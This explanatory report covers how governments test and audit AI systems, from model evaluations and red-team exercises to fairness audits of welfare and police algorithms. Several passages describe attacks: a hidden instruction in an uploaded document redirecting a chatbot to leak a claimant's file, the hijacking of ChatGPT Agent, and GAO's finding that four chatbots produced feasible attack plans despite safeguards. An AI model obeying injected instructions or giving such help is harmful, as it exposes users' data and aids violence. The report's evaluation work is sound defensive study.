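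This could help with a weakness in the US rules, which let an agency give its test questions to the supplier and accept the score the supplier reports. If the welfare agency could give its 500 housing questions to NIST instead, the contractor would never see them. That is still some way off, because the first of AITE's four phases has three image-analysis tasks, from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST is accepting very few other tests or models in that phase and only a small number in the next. Even if NIST accepted the housing questions, the agency would have to submit the contractor's whole chatbot, including its documents, to learn much about the service.

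### Testing before release

CAISI also tests models before their public release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). The public has seen only a small part of this work. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings (NIST, 2026).

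On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creating a second programme led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. NIST only advises, through the commerce secretary.

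The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials must protect the companies' secrets, and the order rules out any compulsory licence for new models. Trump rejected a 90-day period in an earlier draft, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The programme covers one kind of risk, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it gives sound advice or treats people fairly.

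The program is more voluntary before a model's release than after it. The NSA can test any model on the market and label it "covered", using a benchmark that the developer can't see or contest. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, objected that "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Testing and labeling an unreleased model would be much harder for the NSA if the developer declined to take part.

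The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that may take part would learn the details, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those at a meeting the next day. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

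Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued federal agencies to see the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. Despite an agreement between the two sides that month, the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

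One argument for some secrecy is that a published hacking benchmark could help attackers measure and improve their own tools. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes this risk, but adds that customers and researchers can't tell whether officials apply hidden rules consistently. The risk is a reason to withhold the test items, but less clearly a reason to withhold the names of participants or the procedure for challenging a result.

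The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. Because these centres get their money from the government and not from developers, they would be more independent of companies such as OpenAI than of the officials whose standard they were checking.

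On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that the accord is also voluntary and includes independent audits, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

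### From a model's score to a working chatbot

Suppose the contractor picks a model with excellent test results for the housing chatbot. For each question, a search program looks for the right page in the document store, and the model writes an answer from the page it finds. If the search finds the right page 90% of the time, and the model answers correctly 98% of the time with the right page but never with the wrong one, the chatbot will be right in about 88% of cases. That is below CDDO's default pass mark of 92%, and even a perfect model would only raise it to 90%. The contractor has to improve the search to reach the pass mark, but testing the model alone would not reveal this.

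The contractor's instructions can also make a chatbot's answers worse. If Z.ai's prompt about layout can shift mathematics scores by 5–10%, an instruction to keep answers under 80 words could plausibly make a chatbot leave out an exception that applies to the claimant. The agency may also be using a different version of the model from the one the laboratory tested. CAISI warns that its results for GLM-5.2 might not hold for the service that Z.ai or another company hosts, especially on security and safeguards.

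Giving a model tools adds ways it can fail. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead a claimant, but if the contractor also lets it open case files and send emails, a hidden instruction in an uploaded tenancy agreement could make it send the claimant's file to a stranger. None of 31 known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but that would give only a little reassurance, because an attacker can write a new one for this particular chatbot.

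In 2025 CAISI's researchers found such a failure in a commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. They found two software flaws, combined them with a known hijacking technique, and took over another user's agent about half the time, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws useless to an attacker because of other protections. This account comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Testing the model and the surrounding software separately would probably have missed the attack.

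A poor score can also overstate the risk a model poses in a particular use. A model that is easy to hijack does much less harm in a chatbot with no tools and no access to personal data. A claimant who tricks the housing chatbot into writing malicious code would embarrass the agency, but the agency has more serious risks to worry about.

### Why model tests are still worth having

The main argument for testing by government evaluators is cost. Hundreds of agencies and contractors may build on the same model, and it would be wasteful for each to test it from scratch. Few welfare agencies could build a simulated company network or pay someone to find attacks on a browser. One good public report can serve all of them, and each can spend its own money testing what only it has, such as its document store and the questions its claimants ask.

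State evaluators also have knowledge that agencies and suppliers lack. Anthropic said in its published account of the work, reported by CyberScoop, that governments bring expertise in intelligence analysis and in how attackers think. British and American testers found a jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt the whole architecture of its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. The testers had more than black-box access, including access to the system Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks.

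Model tests can also give early warning. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release it for download. A contractor who read that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks could choose another model or give Kimi K3 fewer tools. Bad results are more useful to the contractor than good ones because a weakness in the model will usually carry over into the chatbot unless the contractor addresses it, whereas connecting the wrong documents can be enough to undo a strength.

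For this to work, the people who build and buy systems have to see the results. Under the June order, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If the NSA finds a serious weakness in the model behind the housing chatbot, the order doesn't require anyone to tell the welfare agency.

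## Red-team exercises

The welfare agency can't count on a government laboratory to attack its housing chatbot, so it would have to organise an exercise itself, with no standard procedure to copy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared past exercises and found that they differed in their purpose (often vague), what the testers attacked, who the testers were, and what the organisers did with the results. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), most exercises on generative AI have had only four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse what they find.

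### Ten steps for the housing chatbot

For a service that people depend on, the agency would probably need more than that:

1. Set the scope and the threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want and what they are able to do. For the chatbot, that could include a landlord after a tenant's details and an honest claimant who words her question badly.
2. Agree the rules of engagement. Testers need written permission, a copy of the system filled with invented claimants, and someone to call if they come across real personal data.
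3. Choose the testers. A security specialist knows about prompt injection, but a welfare adviser is more likely to notice that an answer about savings is wrong.
4. Write scenarios with a clear goal, such as getting the chatbot to reveal another claimant's address.
5. Log every attempt, including those that fail, with the full conversation and the version of the model.
6. Judge each conversation against criteria written beforehand. The judges should not be the people who ran the attack.
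7. Rate severity by how bad the harm would be, how many people it could reach and how easily someone could repeat it.
8. Report each fault to whoever can fix it, which may be the contractor, the developer or the agency's own staff.
9. Repair the fault, or restrict the service until someone has.
10. Retest with the original attack, with variations on it and with ordinary questions, because a filter that stops an attacker may also block honest claimants.

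Judging the results of a red-team exercise is hard. Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village at the hacker convention DEF CON, argued that the public can't properly red-team a model when the documentation of what it is supposed to do is fragmented, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. Judging is easier for a welfare agency than for someone testing a general-purpose model, because the rules on housing benefit are written down and the judges can look up many of the right answers.

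### From DEF CON to NIST's pilot

In 2023, DEF CON hosted the first big public contest in which participants tried to get past the safeguards of language models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes the quiz-show format, which covered eight models. One chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the organisers' report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. The same concern applies to chatbots that answer questions about benefits, because a claimant who wrongly assumes that her savings disqualify her may include that mistake in her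 question, and the chatbot may agree with her.

Chowdhury's non-profit, Humane Intelligence, then ran the red-teaming for NIST's ARIA pilot. In September and October 2024 it held an online contest open to US residents aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three models. The whole pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

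NIST deliberately chose harmless scenarios. Red-teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner suggest food the user couldn't eat, and a travel planner invent places or routes. The plot twists stood in for private or dangerous information, the meals for faults in personalisation such as harmful bias, and the travel plans for confident falsehoods. An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to share. Many exercises could use this rule, because without it a benefits chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score.

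NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* separate the attackers from the judges, who are called assessors. Across the pilot, seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. Four of them made 964 judgements about risk, which included whether the application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. In another 111 cases they couldn't tell, even though the subject was only television, recipes or travel. The other 223 had no answer because of how the annotator had answered an earlier question.

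Among the definite answers, 29% were yes. In a smaller set that NIST labels "calibrated", 49 of 267 (18%) were yes. Neither figure is the red team's success rate, because NIST pooled the attacks with prepared prompts and ordinary use, and several judgements could concern the same conversation.

NIST also combined the annotators' labels with testers' questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published three examples and warned against comparing applications, so the scores in the table can be compared only within a row. Even those comparisons are rough, because the three kinds of test used different questions.

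| Example | Prepared prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Application B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Application C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Only the travel planner got its worst score from the red team. The television guide did worst in normal use, and the meal planner did worst on a set of only eight prepared prompts. Each system's overall risk score equals the worst of its three results. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that a system that withstands attackers will also do well with other users.

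NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, so developers couldn't use the pilot to certify their applications.

### Office software, nine languages and military medicine

The 30 highest scorers in the online contest went on to a second, in-person exercise on 24–26 October 2024 at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence organised it with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. Four companies or other owners submitted systems, mostly AI for office work, and two teams tried to make them fail in six categories of risk. The testers also judged whether NIST's framework for generative AI risks was a useful guide for attackers.

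About 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar generator. One participant wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that the event had brought in people from NIST, CISA and the White House science office, as well as engineers from Microsoft and Meta.

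The government never published the report. In a later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant noted that it was January 2025 at the time and left readers to draw their own conclusions. A new administration took office that month, so political caution is a plausible explanation, but the only public evidence for it is press reports and the participant's hint. An agency using one of the four products couldn't read the testers' findings.

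Late in 2024 Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on a challenge covering nine countries and their languages. Participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias, some in person and some online. Kennedy and colleagues argue that standard lists of AI harms are too general for this, because what counts as an insult or a stereotype depends on local norms. A judge who reads only English would miss many insults and stereotypes in translation. The organisers say the exercise produced data for new benchmarks, which Singapore's government is developing. The people who designed the challenge also wrote the paper, which gives no count of failures, so it is better evidence that such an exercise is feasible than of how biased the models were.

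In January 2025, the US Defense Department announced the results of a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise, run by Humane Intelligence, on the use of language models in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

The best feature of this design was the choice of testers. A doctor can see that a summary has dropped a drug allergy, which most hackers would miss. But the faults in the announcement are only "possible" ones, since somebody still has to check each report, and several testers may have described the same fault.

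### A covert test by Congress's auditors

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites a 2023 White House definition of AI red-teaming as structured testing, often in collaboration with developers. In spring 2026, by contrast, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, tested four commercial chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling their developers. GAO's report on the test, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October 2026 and was released to the public on 18 November.

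Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how someone could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or cause economic harm. GAO chose two attack scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It picked the four most used chatbots and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO does not disclose its prompts or which chatbot gave which answer.

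All four produced information that could help an attacker, each in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Their safeguards sometimes led to refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but did not stop them from producing the information. GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. This check was valuable because a chatbot can write a frightening plan that would never work, and a tester without expertise might record it as a serious failure.

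GAO also says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The claim about speed has less support than the claim about feasibility, because GAO ran four tests, one for each chatbot, and had no comparison group trying to do the same work with a search engine.

GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than GAO had asked for, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the safeguards had still failed: "We got the nefarious information that we were after".

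All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. They also generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it uses several layers of safeguards because any one of them could fail. It also disputed the comparison between models.

That last objection is fair when it comes to ranking the chatbots, because with one scenario per chatbot, nobody can separate the difficulty of the scenario from the strength of the safeguards. It weakens GAO's main finding less, since that finding concerns whether each product could fail. The companies' claim of improvement may well be true, since developers update models often, but only another test could confirm it.

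### What 300 clean conversations prove

The dispute over those 300 prompts is partly about statistics. Suppose the welfare agency draws 300 of the housing chatbot's conversations at random, caseworkers check them all, and none contains a harmful mistake. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of getting 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the agency can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

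(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If caseworkers check 300 of a chatbot's conversations and find no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%, or roughly three divided by the number of conversations checked. If the chatbot has a million conversations a year, the true number of failures could be zero, but this sample is too small to rule out 10,000. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, or 100 failures a year, caseworkers would have to check about 30,000 conversations without finding a mistake. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

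The result is much weaker for small groups. If only 15 of the 300 conversations came from people in temporary accommodation, finding no failures in those 15 is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The agency may care most about these claimants, so it should deliberately sample more of them and report their results separately.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a red-team exercise, because a red-teamer doesn't choose conversations at random. She guesses where the system is weak, tries something, reads the answer and adjusts. Suppose the chatbot misleads one ordinary claimant in 10,000, and she discovers a wording that makes it fail nine times out of ten. If she uses it 100 times, she will log about 90 failures. That 90% is the failure rate for her wording and doesn't measure how often other people get bad advice.

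The number of findings is no better as a measure. It rises with the number of testers, their skill and the hours they have. It also depends on how finely the organisers count, since they could report those 90 failures as one finding or as 90. So the 139 findings from CAMLIS and the 800 from the Defense Department don't show which systems were safer. A low count may only mean that the testers were tired or had the wrong expertise. NIST lists the enormous number of possible attacks in natural language as one of the difficulties in testing AI security, and no team can try more than a tiny part of them.

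The success rate per prompt can also make a system look safer than it is, as in GAO's dispute with the company. An attacker needs only one useful answer and can keep trying. If each prompt had a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 300 prompts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances could be higher.

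Organisers can still get useful numbers if they fix the conditions in advance. They might give 20 testers four hours each and report that 12 of them obtained another claimant's address. After the contractor repairs the chatbot, 20 similar testers can repeat the exercise. ARIA collected some of the relevant data by asking each red-teamer how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took, though people's own counts may be unreliable.

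If two teams work separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. If one finds 40 weaknesses and the other 30, with 20 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 between them, which leaves about ten. This assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number left is probably higher.

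### Is it for show, and whom does it serve?

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they say that presenting it as a solution to every possible risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises a similar worry that some exercises are more of a performance than a way to reduce risk, because the field hasn't agreed on their scope, their structure or how to assess the results.

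Practitioners have some evidence that red-teaming is useful. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) presents eight lessons and five case studies from red-teaming more than 100 products at Microsoft, concentrating on harms likely to occur in the real world. A company probably wouldn't repeat an exercise that often if it never found anything useful. But Microsoft was testing its own products and chose which cases to publish, so the paper can't establish how well red-teaming works for outsiders who have to rely on the results.

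An agency can tell in advance whether its exercise is for show by asking which results would delay the launch. If nobody can name one, the exercise will not affect the decision, however skilled the testers are, and the money would be better spent checking ordinary conversations.

Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, studied who benefits from public red-teaming through 26 interviews and observation of three events. They found that organisers let members of the public test systems that companies had already built but gave them no say in what to build, and they ask whether such events protect the public or use it as a resource. The interviews can't establish how common either is, but the exercises above show the same imbalance. At CAMLIS, for instance, the systems' owners applied to have them tested, while people the systems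 might affect had no comparable way to nominate one.

They also criticise the focus on typing prompts. Military and security red teams have traditionally examined organisations as well as technology. A tester may discover by chatting with the housing chatbot that it quotes last year's savings limit. Interviewing staff as well may reveal that nobody is responsible for replacing old leaflets in the document store, and that the same mistake will return next year.

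Kennedy and colleagues defend public exercises because a large, varied group knows things about local language and customs that a developer's staff do not, and because small companies get testing they couldn't otherwise afford. They also argue that involving a public body makes the exercise serve the public interest and helps civil society keep its power to set the agenda. CAMLIS is a weak example for this last argument, since the public body stayed anonymous and the report never came out. Singapore is a better one, because a named government agency took part and plans to use the data. Singh and colleagues credit public events with teaching people how these systems fail, which has some value even if the developer ignores the findings.

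### What happens to the findings

Publishing the details of a red-team exercise is not always the right goal. GAO, for example, had good reason to withhold its prompts, because they would help an attacker. But whoever repairs the system needs those details.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text. Developers told the researchers that this isn't enough, because the same model comes in several versions and through several products, and a fault may appear in only one. Eight of the 12 coordinate with others after they receive a report, and nine allow public disclosure.

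The forms also cover different kinds of problems. CISA's form, which has at least 18 required fields, is for security incidents. A welfare adviser whose client got wrong advice from the housing chatbot would have nothing to report there, because wrong advice is not a security incident.

Hackers and researchers involved with DEF CON want a catalogue of AI flaws like the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which has given software flaws standard identifiers since 1999. Nearly 500 people tested models at the convention, Slashdot reports, and even beginners found weaknesses. Shared identifiers would let an agency check whether a known flaw affects a model it uses, and make it easier to tell whether two testers have found the same flaw. A flaw in ordinary software usually belongs to particular versions, and a patch removes it. The analogy is limited because a language model may give a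 bad answer on one occasion and a good one on the next, and its developer may be unable to remove a weakness without retraining it.

FLARE-AI, proposed by Longpre and colleagues, is a standard form for reporting flaws. The person reporting a flaw first answers a few questions about its type, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. There are between 17 and 30 fields in total, six of which are always required. The system produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can send to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. Red-teamers and security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that helped develop it, which makes developers more likely to read the reports but doesn't oblige them to fix anything.

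FLARE-AI is not intended to send reports to the government agencies that use AI or the contractors that build systems for them. A tester can download her report and send it to a welfare agency herself, but only if the agency has published an address for such reports. The agency's contract would also need to require the contractor to investigate the reports and to let the tester retry the attack after the repair.

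## Measuring error on real cases

An auditor can measure how often a system fails the people an agency uses it on by taking real or realistic cases, establishing the right answer for each and counting the system's mistakes. A red team can't measure this. The audit is easier when the system gives a simple answer, such as "investigate this claim" or "these two faces match", than when it writes a paragraph about housing benefit.

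### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose the welfare agency also buys a model that picks out people for its fraud investigators. A false positive is an honest person whom the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudster whom it misses. Auditors turn these counts into rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the model flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of fraudsters whom it misses.
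- Precision is the share of flagged people who did commit fraud.

Take 100,000 benefit recipients, of whom 2% commit fraud. The model catches 70% of the fraudsters and flags 5% of the honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,300 | 93,700 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,400 ÷ 6,300, or 22%, so nearly four out of five people on the investigators' list have done nothing wrong. A false positive rate of only 5% produces this many wrong flags because there are 49 honest recipients for every fraudster. Overall accuracy is even more misleading than the false positive rate, because the model is right about 94.5% of people, while a model that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of them.

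Now suppose that 20,000 of the recipients are migrants, who commit fraud at the same 2% rate but for whom the model's false positive rate is 10%. The model wrongly flags 1,960 of them instead of 980, and precision for the group drops to 12.5%. Migrants make up a fifth of all recipients but a third of those wrongly flagged. The overall false positive rate rises only from 5% to 6%, so an auditor who looks only at the totals could easily miss the problem.

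Precision is the easiest of these rates to measure, because investigators check the flagged people anyway. To estimate the false negative rate, someone also has to investigate people the model did not flag. In the example, a random check of 1,000 of them would find about six frauds. From so few cases, the auditor could conclude only that the model had missed between about 200 and 1,200 fraudsters in total.

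### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Investigators searched some of their homes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model. The journalists got access through freedom of information requests and months of negotiation, and getting all the material took nearly two years. Of the dozens of cities they approached, only Rotterdam handed over both its code and its trained model. The city withheld the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead, but the journalists found the individual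 records, without names, in the code behind the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

The model used 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. They kept the other variables the same and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made them about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group.

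This method can also show that a trait matters less than it seems. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the factor was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share.

Age affected the scores most, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. The model therefore had very few examples of how young recipients behave.

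None of these figures is an error rate, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of past investigations. The journalists knew whom the model flagged but not who had broken the rules. If young people break the rules more often, an accurate model would flag more young people. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some violation in about 21% of recipients, so if both figures describe the same population, around 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule.

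Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it never used the code. The city says it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove, and it accepted the journalists' overall findings.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was more willing to cooperate. In January 2023 Lighthouse filed a public records request about Smart Check, a model the city was developing to screen new welfare applications, and the city complied at once. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

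Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, not including gender or ethnicity, and sent high-scoring applications to an investigator. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

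The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications with nothing to investigate. The gap nearly disappeared on the old cases.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate barely changed. In late November it announced that it would shelve the project.

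Lighthouse suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may explain some of it, since the pilot lasted only three months.

The pilot also could not show whether Smart Check was fairer than the city's staff, because the model had completely replaced their screening. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each would have allowed a comparison. The comparison matters because the staff's screening was also biased, with women more likely than men to be wrongly investigated.

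### Choosing between fairness measures

Whether Smart Check was unfair, and to whom, depends on the measure of fairness. Lighthouse gives these figures for the first version. A flag is wrong if the application did not deserve investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
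| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every row except the last, where a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. This difference in base rates causes the conflict.

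If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of fraudsters caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the welfare agency's model catches 70% of fraudsters and flags 5% of honest people in each of two groups, but 2% of the first group commit fraud and 4% of the second. Precision is 22% in the first group and 37% in the second. To make a flag equally reliable in both groups while still catching 70% of fraudsters, the agency could let the false positive rate in the second group rise to about 10%. It would then flag honest people in the second group about twice as often as in the first.

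If two groups have different base rates of fraud, a model that catches some fraudsters and flags some honest people can't have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and precision in both groups, however it is adjusted. A badly built model can still improve on several measures at once before it reaches this limit, so Lighthouse overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

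Somebody has to choose which error rate to equalise across groups. Amsterdam tried to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its correction for nationality then widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

The base rates may be wrong, because they come from caseworkers' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the data would show a higher base rate for them, and a model trained on those data would look more accurate than it was.

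### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The test counts as second-party because the Home Office also bought the software, although NPL is independent of Cognitec and the Home Office calls the testing independent.

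The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used images of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, so that the laboratory knew for certain who was in each one. It mixed these images into a database of about 180,000, nearly all real custody photos. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match in the second group is false, and the person in the matching custody photo may become a suspect.

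Results depend on the threshold, the similarity score that a custody photo must reach before the software lists it.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
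| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At 0.80, a search with a photo of a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one with a photo of a white woman. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so comparing results by ethnicity alone would have hidden how much of the problem concerned women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

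Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say which threshold the police use. According to the Home Office summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In NPL's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests the police use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least about 10% of searches for Black women gave a false match. The summary describes this as a problem in "a limited set of circumstances".

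Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs had learned of the bias more than a year earlier, in September 2024, and raised the threshold, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. In NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated only about 7% of correct matches. So either most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people, or real police images are so much worse than the test photos that correct matches also score poorly. To find out which, the police would have to check how many of their leads were right.

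Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers. The public saw the report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

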